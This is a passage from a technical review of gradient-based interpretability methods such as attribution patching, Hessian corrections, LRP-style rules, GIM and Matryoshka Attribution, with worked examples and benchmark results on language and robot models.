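Attribution patching uses a single gradient, so it treats the output as a linear function of the activation. The error of this approximation depends on how far the patch moves the activation and how sharply the output curves along the way.

### The error of a linear estimate

Let M(a) be the output as a function of one activation a, with the rest of the run fixed, and let a patch change a to a + δ. Taylor's theorem splits the true effect into three parts:

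M(a + δ) − M(a) = M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + remainder

The first-order term is the attribution patching score, and the second-order term and the remainder are its error. For example, suppose M(a) = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, so δ = 2. The true change in M is 9 − 1 = 8. The derivative at 1 is 2, so the score is 2 × 2 = 4, which is 4 too low. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4. This is the whole error because a quadratic function has no remainder.

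The score's error can grow faster than the size of the patch. Suppose the output is the square of the activation. Patching the activation from 1 to 2 has a true effect of 3 and a score of 2, so the error is 1. Patching it from 1 to 3 has a true effect of 8 and a score of 4, so doubling the patch quadruples the error. The error also depends on the direction of the patch. For the reverse patch, from 3 to 1, the true effect is −8, but the derivative at 3 is 6 and the score is −12. The score now overestimates the size of the effect instead of underestimating it, so noising and denoising the same activation can produce opposite errors.

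If a is a vector, the Hessian H replaces M″, and the second-order term becomes ½δᵀHδ. H is the matrix of second derivatives for every pair of coordinates. If the Hessian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the path, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, which grows with the cube of the patch's length.

### Flat regions, cancellation and compensation

The softmax in each attention head of a transformer has flat regions that can hide an effect, as in the earlier example of min(x, 1). A head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from, and softmax turns the dot products of the query and keys into attention weights. When one key's dot product is much larger than the rest, its weight is close to 1, and small changes in the dot products barely affect it.

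If only that key changes, its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is its lead over the other keys combined. A lead of 6 gives a weight of 0.998. A patch that lowers the lead by 8, to −2, reduces the weight to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. The derivative at a lead of 6 is 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.02.

AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by recomputing the attention weights with the patched query or key, instead of using the gradient for the softmax step. It then multiplies the change in the weights by the output's gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues tested the method on the language model Pythia-12B, using one prompt that asks for Barcelona's country and another that asks for Beijing's. Ordinary attribution patching had ranked many important queries and keys far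 too low, and the change corrected most of these mistakes.

Scores can also be far too small when an activation's effects partly cancel. An activation can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers compute. Suppose a neuron's direct effect is +10 and its indirect effect is −9, so patching it changes the output by 1. If the gradient estimates the direct effect correctly but the indirect effect as −9.99, the score is 0.01, so an 11% error in the indirect effect makes the score a hundred times too small.

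Kramár and colleagues respond with GradDrop. For each layer in turn, they recompute the scores with the gradient through that layer set to zero. They then add up the absolute values and divide by one less than the number of layers. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the neuron's whole indirect effect goes through layer 9. Dropping layer 9 gives a score of 10, dropping the neuron's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 10.1/11 = 0.92, which is high enough for an analyst to notice the neuron.

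GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for every layer. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose scores it corrected most clearly, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation was between indirect routes. Cancellation also tends to be specific to a pair of prompts, and GradDrop helps less when scores are averaged over many pairs.

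Later layers can also compensate for a change, which raises the question of what a score ought to predict. Suppose a head adds 5 to a logit, and a backup head adds 3.5 when the first is missing. Patching the first head then lowers the logit by only 1.5, although its direct contribution is 5. A gradient score could match either number. If the backup responds proportionally to any loss, the gradient includes its response and gives 1.5. If the backup starts only when the first head is almost silent, the gradient misses it and gives 5. (GIM and RelP, which change the rules of the backward pass, address some of these distortions.)

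Scores that are too high do less harm than scores that are too low. Patching the top candidates, as Nanda recommends, reveals any scores that are too high, but a component with a mistakenly low score never gets tested. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the remaining components and use the results to bound the largest effect they could have missed. In their tests, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than the alternatives, and it was only somewhat worse on two unrelated prompts. But they compared rankings and did not measure how close the scores were to the patching effects.

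### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026) measured this in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, using three tasks and models ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B (9 billion).

The best-known task is indirect-object identification (IOI), as in Nanda's John and Mary example. The prompt names two people and repeats one name, and the model should continue with the other. In the altered prompt, one name is different. Kramár and colleagues, for example, pair a sentence in which Michael gives Jessica a drink with one in which Ashley gives one to Michael. The task suits patching because the two prompts have the same grammar and line up token by token. Researchers have also worked out in detail which heads GPT-2 small uses for it.

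In the greater-than task, the prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 32. The third task is to complete a factual statement. For these two tasks, Zhang and Wang altered the prompt by replacing an early token with a random one. The output was always the log-probability of the correct next token.

Their main measure is the average gap between score and true effect for the five attention heads with the largest patching effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last two columns of the table show this error after the Hessian corrections described below.

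| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Greater-than | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
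| Greater-than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.6% | not reported |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The errors depended more on the task than on the size of the model. They were 15% to 22% on IOI and 42% to 69% on factual prompts. An analyst who trusted the scores on factual prompts would therefore badly misjudge how much the most important heads contribute, even if the list of heads was roughly right.

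The scores were much less accurate for whole hidden states than for heads. The median relative error over all measured components was 4.1% for heads and 45.4% for hidden states in Pythia-410M, and 5.1% and 42.1% in GPT-2 small. This fits Nanda's earlier suspicion that replacing a larger component has a less linear effect. Layer normalisation may be part of the reason, because it divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Nanda recommends treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient, since a hidden state and its replacement usually have similar sizes even if they point in different directions. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help with hidden states but have not tested it on them.

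### Where the curvature arises

Zhang and Wang attribute the error mainly to the network after the patched component, not to the component itself. For a hidden state this has to be true, because everything that happens to it happens in later layers. For a neuron, one can separate the two sources. If z is the neuron's input and a = f(z) is its activation, then

d²M/dz² = M′(a) f″(z) + M″(a) f′(z)²

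The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function, and the second from the rest of the network.

In three model families, the full second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z) and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). When Zhang and Wang used ½f″(z)δ² to correct the scores, the error rose above 750%. However, that formula omits the factor M′(a), which converts a change in the neuron into a change in the output, so the failed correction is weak evidence about where the curvature arises.

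Their other measurements suggest that a neuron's activation function strongly affects the error in its score. Patching a neuron just before this function has the same effect as patching it just after. Yet the median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, so most of the error came from the function. Scoring neurons after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues do, avoids this error, but hidden states have no equivalent fix.

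### The Hessian correction

The obvious correction is to add the second-order term to the score. This requires only the product of the Hessian H with δ, not the full Hessian, which would be far too large to compute. One backward pass gives the gradient g. A second pass differentiates g · δ with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ. The second-order term is the dot product of Hδ with ½δ. In Zhang and Wang's timings, this took just under three times as long as attribution patching alone.

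The second-order correction is exact for M(a) = a², but for other functions it can overshoot when the patch is large. If M(a) = ln a and the patch changes a from 1 to 4, the true effect is 1.39 and the gradient score is 3. Adding the second-order term, −4.5, gives a corrected score of −1.5, which has the wrong sign and a larger error than the gradient score. Splitting the patch into three equal steps and recomputing the gradient and Hessian at each gives 1.15.

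The same thing happened in Pythia-410M on IOI, where a single correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%. Dividing the patch into five steps brought the error down to 18.0%. In theory, using K steps makes the bound on the remaining error K² times smaller.

On factual prompts, neither version helped much. In Pythia-410M, the error fell only from 68.7% to 64.4% with five steps. Applying IG to each head separately gave an error of 63.9% with the same amount of compute. An error this large is puzzling, because IG for a single head should converge to the patching effect as the number of steps grows. On the Pythia-410M IOI task, its error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path, or the estimates and the patches differ for a reason unrelated to curvature. Until we know which, we can't assume that more steps will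 remove the remaining error.

Running IG separately for each head also takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so 10 steps take 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which adds up to about 25 GPU-days for one task. Zhang and Wang save time by computing a single Hessian product for all components and reading each component's correction from it. In general, such a product includes interactions between components, which play no part when only one component is patched. In the toy network y = h₁h₂ from earlier, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, removing h₁ lowers y by 2, and the plain gradient gives the correct estimate of −2. A correction from the joint product would change the estimate to −1, which is h₁'s share of the output rather than the effect of removing it.

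### Knowing which scores to distrust

The second-order term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as

R = |½δᵀHδ| / |attribution patching score|

For a², patching a from 1 to 3 gives R = 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the score. Patching a from 1 to 1.1 gives R = 0.01/0.2 = 0.05.

In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging scores with an R above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad scores, meaning those off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged scores were bad. R did much better when the quarter of components that the patch moved least were excluded. Among the rest, a bad score had a higher R than a good one more than 97% of the time.

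In GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads achieved 97% of the possible improvement on IOI with 28% of the computation, by Zhang and Wang's figures. But computing R takes the same Hessian product as the one-step correction, so an analyst who has computed R also has the corrected score. R is more useful for deciding which components to patch or correct in multiple steps.

Head L4H11 in GPT-2 small is an example of how useful such a warning can be. On IOI, patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Its attribution patching score was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th, so keeping the top 20 heads by that score would have excluded it. Its R was 1.32, far above the threshold. The Hessian correction raised its score to 0.404 and its rank to 12th, within the top 20, although the corrected score was still only about half the true effect.

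Rankings were otherwise fairly accurate on this task. The top 20 heads by attribution patching included 19 of the true top 20, and the correction added the missing one. Researchers who want a list of candidates can therefore tolerate larger errors than those who need the size of an effect.

### Learning the errors from a few patches

Errors also follow patterns, so they can be estimated from a sample. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt the errors of many components have the same sign. They patch a small sample of components with both high and low scores, then add the sample's median error to every score they haven't checked. The few very large errors barely affect the median, so adding it doesn't correct them. To handle those errors, the researchers use their remaining measurements to patch the components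 with the highest scores.

With 256 patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than patching only the top-scored neurons for the same amount of time. In Qwen3-32B, the error was 14% to 18% lower. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead used the median error of the top-scored neurons, the average error rose in eight of nine settings.

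A component's error also tends to recur across prompts, so averaging scores over a large dataset doesn't remove it. A correction learned on separate prompts reduced the error of the averaged scores by 75% to 79% for factual completion in two models, but increased it by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias in the IOI result, because they took most of their measurements on prompts where a component scored high.

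### Two robot models

Most tests of attribution patching use a handful of language tasks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) shows how poorly success in one model carries over to another. It examined two models that control robots, Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

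The researchers took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of household-style tasks and changed the instructions. Some changes were mild, such as using a synonym or a more general word. Others reversed a direction ("left" became "right"), named an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. The researchers scored the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, then patched a selection of layers to check the scores. The output they used was the error between the model's predicted movement and the recorded one.

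The scores closely matched the patching effects in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but in π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, indistinguishable from zero. The worst failure in π0.5 involved reversed directions. At four layers, the scores were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while patching had negative effects of at least 0.05 in magnitude, so the scores had the wrong sign and were dozens of times too small. Without the reversed directions, the correlation was still only 0.097, although the ranking of the effects improved somewhat.

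Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible, and that self-repair may explain some negative scores in late layers, but they tested neither idea. The two models differ in many ways, including how instructions reach the movement generator, so comparing them can't establish the cause. An analyst relying on the gradient in π0.5 would have concluded that restoring the original activations at those layers barely changes the prediction error, but restoring them reduces the error considerably.

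### Circuits that change with the data and the settings

Even a score that perfectly predicts the effect of a patch applies only to the prompts it was computed on. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effects of patching edges in GPT-2 small on many inputs. For a typical edge, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. Because these effects were exact, the variation reflects real differences in how much an edge matters from input to input, not gradient error. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean, so the approximation added considerable noise.

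This variation affects which edges are included in a circuit. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets for each task and used EAP-IG to find a circuit on each, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.561 for the resampled datasets, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.799, and generating new datasets gave 0.790. The Llama circuits were less stable than those of GPT-2 small.

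Changing the settings had a greater effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges when it summed the scores and used average activations as the baseline, but only 10 edges when it took the median of the scores and used activations from the altered prompt. The two circuits shared three edges, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet each gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so this measure of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

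The equally low overlaps on IOI are less informative. One pair of circuits shared a single edge, but every circuit in the comparison disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Since none of them reproduced the model's behaviour well, it isn't surprising that they differed from each other.

The way the prompt is altered also affects the result. In one experiment, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings of GPT-2 small. The circuit changed with the amount of noise, and the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of about 0.2. Stronger noise makes the patch larger, so the circuit should change somewhat even when the effects are computed exactly.

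Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. But the index counts every edge equally, so a circuit could fall short of 0.8 because its weakest edges appear only some of the time, even if the edges with the largest effects appear every time.

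## Do changed gradient rules or learned masks give better scores?

The Hessian correction keeps the ordinary gradient and adds a term to correct its estimate. Other methods change the gradient itself by using different backward-pass rules at the steps where ordinary derivatives are misleading. Mask learning trains a ranking of components directly.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Most of the changed rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues designed in 2015 to score the pixels behind an image classifier's prediction. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to score attention heads. LRP takes the output, for example a logit of 5, and calls that number the relevance. It then works backwards through the layers and divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. For a linear layer, where zⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ, the rule is

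Rᵢ = Σⱼ (wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

with a tiny number added to zⱼ to avoid division by zero. If z = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and z has a relevance of 5, the first input gets 3 and the second gets 2.

The relevances in each layer therefore add up to the output, a property that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls layer-wise conservation. It amounts to completeness with a baseline of zero. Dividing a unit's relevance by its activation gives a coefficient that takes the place of the derivative. In a purely linear network, this coefficient equals the derivative, so LRP gives the same scores as input-times-gradient. The two methods differ at nonlinear steps, where one can usually implement LRP as ordinary backpropagation by treating certain terms as constants.

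*XAI for Transformers* (2022) blamed attention heads and layer normalisation for most of the unreliability of gradient explanations in transformers, and froze terms in both. Two later methods build on this. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for passing credit through the attention weights. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put the LRP coefficient ρ into the formula for attribution patching:

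score = (h − h′) · ρ

RelP takes no more passes than attribution patching.

### Frozen terms and the half rule

Because layer normalisation divides a hidden state by its size, doubling the state leaves the result unchanged. The input-times-gradient scores of its coordinates therefore sum to almost zero, however much the output depends on them. For example, root-mean-square normalisation, a common variant, divides the state (3, 4) by √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, so the first coordinate becomes 3/3.54 = 0.85. The input-times-gradient scores for this output are 0.54 and −0.54. Treating the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient changes the scores to 0.85 and 0, which sum to the output.

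Freezing the divisor also gives the exact effect of a patch if the replacement has the same length as the original state. Replacing (3, 4) with (5, 0) raises the first output by 0.57. The frozen rule predicts 0.57, while the ordinary gradient predicts 0.91. But setting only the second coordinate to zero gives (3, 0), a shorter state, and this raises the first output by 0.57. The frozen rule predicts no change, while the ordinary gradient predicts 0.54.

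Activation functions such as SiLU multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input, as in x · σ(x). RelP and AttnLRP treat this factor as a constant, which replaces the derivative with f(x)/x, the average slope between 0 and x. IG with a zero baseline computes the same average but needs many gradients. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the average slope is 1/2 and the score is 1, which is the correct effect of setting x to 0. The rule can be wrong for other baselines. For example, it predicts a drop of 0.25 when x moves from 2 to 1.5, but the output doesn't change.

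RelP treats attention weights as constants, so it credits the values (the transformed vectors a head reads from other positions) but not the queries and keys that determine where the head reads. A component that only directs a later head's attention therefore scores zero, even if patching it would change the model's answer.

Input-times-gradient counts a product once for each factor, as in the toy network y = h₁h₂, so products need their own rule. The half rule halves each factor's score, which lowers each unit's score in the toy network from 2 to 1. Like conductance scores, the halved scores are complete, meaning they add up to the output, but each is only half the effect of removing that unit. RelP and AttnLRP apply the half rule to the products in gated MLP blocks. AttnLRP also applies it in attention, to attention weights times values and to queries times keys.

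Even with these rules, conservation in a transformer is imperfect. When all its inputs are zero, softmax gives equal weights, not zeros. Achtibat and colleagues assign part of the relevance to this constant, and that part isn't passed further back. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing versions of LRP also lose relevance by ignoring positional encodings, which represent each token's position.

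### How well RelP and AttnLRP did in their own tests

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP's gains were also large on the residual stream but smaller on attention outputs. A correlation only shows that scores are roughly proportional to the true effects, so a method whose scores were all half the right size could still correlate well. Unlike attribution patching, RelP also requires someone to choose suitable rules for each architecture.

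Achtibat and colleagues tested how well AttnLRP ranks input tokens by relevance. They had Llama-2-7B predict the next word in Wikipedia text, replaced the input tokens from most to least relevant and then in reverse, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's confidence. AttnLRP scored 10.9, compared with 7.9 for the frozen-attention method from *XAI for Transformers*, 4.1 for IG and 0.2 for input-times-gradient.

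Achtibat and colleagues demonstrated AttnLRP on internal units in the small model Phi-1.5, which continues "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". AttnLRP gave a high score to a neuron that is most active on text about cold. When they switched that neuron off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote about a candy store instead. Since they changed both neurons together, the result provides little evidence about whether the first neuron's score was accurate.

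### GIM and the softmax

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) introduces Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), a method meant to handle redundancy in attention. The paper borrows an analogy from the causality theorist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have killed him, so changing one soldier's action at a time would make it seem that neither mattered. The same problem arises when an attention head reads similar information from several positions, because lowering the attention to one position shifts weight to the others and the output barely changes.

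GIM changes only the backward pass, where it recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature. It divides the query-key dot products by a number T above 1, which makes the attention weights more even. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora et al.) uses T = 2 in its implementation.

Suppose a head reads from three positions with dot products 6, 6 and 0. The first two positions have the value 1 and the last has 0, so the output is 0.999. The output's derivative with respect to either large dot product is 0.0006, but at T = 2 it is 0.0059, nearly ten times as large. The table compares the resulting estimates with the true effects.

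| Change | True drop in output | Ordinary gradient | Gradient at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dot product falls from 6 to 0 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.036 |
| Both fall from 6 to 0 | 0.332 | 0.007 | 0.071 |

GIM's estimate is much worse when one position changes and much better when both do, although the estimate for both is still almost five times too small. Its higher temperature therefore helps find positions that matter together, but makes it worse at predicting what happens when only one of them changes. GIM also freezes the divisor in layer normalisation. In Arora and colleagues' implementation, it applies the half rule to products in attention but leaves activation functions unchanged.

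### Credit that depends on the order of multiplication

The half rule can also give different scores to networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of y = x₁ · x₂ · x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where y = 24. If a network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the rule assigns 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, then splits the product's 12 equally between x₁ and x₂. The scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁(x₂x₃) instead, the scores are (12, 6, 6).

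The two networks have the same outputs and gradients for all inputs, and setting any one input to zero reduces the output from 24 to 0 in both. In either network, input-times-gradient gives 24 to each input, and IG with a zero baseline gives 8 to each. AttnLRP's general rule divides credit equally among the factors, so it would also give 8 to each if the network multiplied all three numbers in one step. The difference between its scores for x₁ and x₃ comes entirely from how the multiplication is split into steps.

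To test this beyond arithmetic, You and colleagues trained small attention networks without a softmax to recognise handwritten digits. Without the softmax, the queries, keys and values can be multiplied in either order. The two versions of the network computed the same function, but their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. IG gave identical scores for both versions, but those scores still predicted the effect of removing single pixels poorly, with a correlation of −0.37. AttnLRP's correlations with that effect were close to zero.

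In ordinary transformers the softmax fixes the order of these two products, so the same ambiguity does not arise directly. You et al. instead looked for errors from the softmax rule in these models. They scored the words of film reviews in BERT and compared the scores with the effect of masking one word at a time. On short reviews the correlation was 0.52 when they froze the attention weights, as in *XAI for Transformers*, and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On the same reviews, however, AttnLRP did slightly better when they removed words cumulatively, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 on a measure like the one Achtibat et al. used. On longer reviews, freezing the weights did slightly better on both tests.

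### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which pairs every prompt with a fixed counterpart, compares methods by the circuits they find. It uses GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks are IOI for all four models, multiple-choice questions for all but GPT-2, easy science questions for Gemma and Llama, and addition, subtraction and harder science questions for Llama alone. That makes 12 pairs of task and model.

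A method first ranks the components, which may be nodes (whole attention heads and MLP blocks) or the edges between them. The benchmark keeps the top k and replaces all the others with their values from the counterpart prompt. If D(k) is the resulting difference between the logits of the right answer and the counterpart's answer, the circuit's faithfulness is

Faith(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0))

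Faithfulness is 0 if the circuit does no better than the model with every component replaced, and 1 if it matches the full model. MIB measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the components, and takes the area under the curve, called the circuit performance ratio (CPR).

Arora and colleagues identify two flaws in CPR. First, faithfulness has no upper limit. A circuit that leaves out components that lower the right answer's logit can favour that answer far more strongly than the full model does. If the circuits matched the model at every size, CPR would be about 1, and higher values mean that the circuits exaggerate the model's preference. Second, high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor circuits at others.

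The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. Circuits with half or more of the components account for half of the range, and those with less than a tenth account for only a tenth of it. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, only because faithfulness rises as the last half of the components is added back.

Arora and colleagues therefore add a measure called compactness. At each circuit size, they compute the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterpart's. They average these shares over a logarithmic scale of circuit size, so the range from 0.1% to 1% of the components counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. Unlike CPR, compactness cannot exceed 1, and it does not increase when a circuit exaggerates the right answer's lead.

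### Matryoshka Attribution

Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), named after Russian nesting dolls, learns a ranking by trying out circuits of many sizes. Every component H has a score s_H, which starts at zero. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep, and a pair of prompts.
2. Give every component a weight between 0 and 1, α_H = σ(s_H + c), with the constant c chosen so that the weights sum to k. Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
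3. Run the model with each component set to a blend: α_H times the value it computes in this run, plus 1 − α_H times its value on the counterpart prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the right answer, and use the gradient to adjust the scores.

For example, suppose three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2. With a budget of 1, their weights are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. With a budget of 2, they are 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every weight rises with the budget, so the smaller circuits are nested within the larger ones. Earlier mask-learning methods produce a mask for one size at a time, using a penalty on the number of components kept that needs careful tuning. Training them at a range of sizes took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

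After one step of ordinary gradient descent, MAttr's expected scores are IG scores shifted to average zero, with more weight on the middle of the path. On MIB's nodes, the version without further learning had an average CPR of 1.33, close to IG's 1.30. MAttr reached 2.06 after 500 training steps and 2.30 after 5,000, so the learning accounts for most of its improvement over IG.

On MIB's official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, MAttr for edges had an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and came first on every combination of task and model. This means that its circuits favour the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the full model does. MAttr trains on the same logit difference that CPR measures, so the result shows that it is very good at optimising that difference, but not that its circuits reproduce the model's normal behaviour more closely.

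For edges, the methods rank differently on compactness than on CPR. On the validation prompts, MAttr's compactness averaged 0.83, below EAP-IG's 0.93, although its CPR was higher, at 6.59 against 1.56. Training MAttr more often on small budgets raised its compactness to 0.92 and lowered its CPR only to 6.29. How often MAttr is trained on each budget therefore affects how the two methods compare.

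MAttr's rankings appear to carry over between related tasks. It ranked the same two attention heads in Llama highly for subtraction, addition and calculations with months, and earlier work had linked these heads to arithmetic.

### Where input-times-gradient collapses

Arora and colleagues also ran Llama-3.1-8B on four arithmetic tasks, involving plain addition, months, weekdays and hours. With attention heads and MLP blocks as the components, input-times-gradient had a CPR of 0.14 on every task, while a random ranking scored 0.17 to 0.18. IG scored between 0.91 and 1.20. On four subject-verb agreement tasks in the same model, the two methods were nearly equal, with scores between 1.10 and 1.27. Someone who tested only agreement could have concluded that input-times-gradient, which needs less compute, was good enough.

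When the components were individual MLP neurons, input-times-gradient no longer collapsed on arithmetic. Its CPR was 1.00 to 1.60, slightly above IG's, although its compactness was lower. This fits the finding that linear estimates do worse for larger components. Similarly, on MIB, the results of MAttr and the weaker gradient methods differed mainly on MLP blocks and largely matched on attention heads.

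### Is there one best method?

The table shows Arora and colleagues' results for nodes on the validation prompts, averaged over MIB's 12 pairs. "Exact patching" ranks components by the true effect of changing each one separately.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with attention weights unfrozen | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| GIM | 1.31 | 0.42 |
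| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| IG, 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| IG, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Exact patching, noising | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| Exact patching, denoising | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| MAttr | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Exact patching has no estimation error for single components, but its noising version finds worse circuits than AttnLRP, GIM or IG with 10 steps. On IOI in Llama, its CPR was 0.42, compared with 1.88 for AttnLRP. A likely reason is that noising gives low ranks to components that can replace each other, and the benchmark then removes them all. Denoising misses components that work only in combination, and its ranking is hardly better than random.

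These results explain how a method can rank first at finding circuits but do worse than others at scoring single components. By design, GIM raises the scores of redundant positions, and the half rule gives each factor of a product less than the effect of removing it. Both changes make individual scores less accurate predictions of a patch's effect, but they can improve a ranking used to choose which components to keep together.

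Arora and colleagues' earlier paper on neurons reported that RelP was the best attribution method on MIB, but in *Matryoshka Attribution* it scores well below AttnLRP and GIM, possibly because the set-ups differ. In the newer results, unfreezing RelP's attention weights raises its CPR only from 0.72 to 0.85. AttnLRP differs from that variant only in halving the credit for products in attention, and it reaches 1.32. Without the halving, credit doubles at each such product, so routes through many attention layers can outweigh the rest.

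Small changes in settings can matter as much as the choice of method. IG's CPR rises from 0.82 to 1.30 when the number of steps increases from 5 to 10, then stays about the same at 30. Conductance, the more principled version, scored 0.83 with 5 steps, about the same as the cruder formula.

MAttr leads the table, but it isn't a replacement for the other methods because it learns one ranking for a whole dataset and gives no separate scores for a single prompt. Its scores also have no unit. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because the constant c falls by 10 and the weights stay the same. The scores therefore rank components but don't measure how far the output would fall if one were removed. An analyst still needs patching, or an estimate of it, to measure that.

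A 2024 proof also gives a theoretical reason not to expect a universal score. It shows that any method whose scores are complete and linear, as IG's are, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes in its input. (Linear means that the scores for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate scores.) Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved this, proposed optimising directly for the task at hand. Arora and colleagues present MAttr as a method of this kind, since the analyst supplies the loss. The analyst must therefore decide what a good circuit is before training starts, including whether it should reproduce the model's mistakes and how much to favour small circuits.

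## Does a score at a token's position belong to that word?

Analysts usually display scores on hidden states as a heatmap, with the prompt's words along one side, the layers along the other, and brighter cells for higher scores. A bright cell above "in" doesn't necessarily show that the model relied on the word "in", because after the first attention block, the state above a word also depends on other words. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls this effect context mixing. In "The Colosseum is in", the late states above "in" determine the choice of "Rome", so they will score high. Yet replacing "in" with "within" probably wouldn't change the answer, while replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" would.

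For this reason, scores tend to concentrate at the last position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in five models, 64% to 74% of the total EAP-IG score across token positions is at the position where the model makes its prediction.

### Hidden Token Attribution

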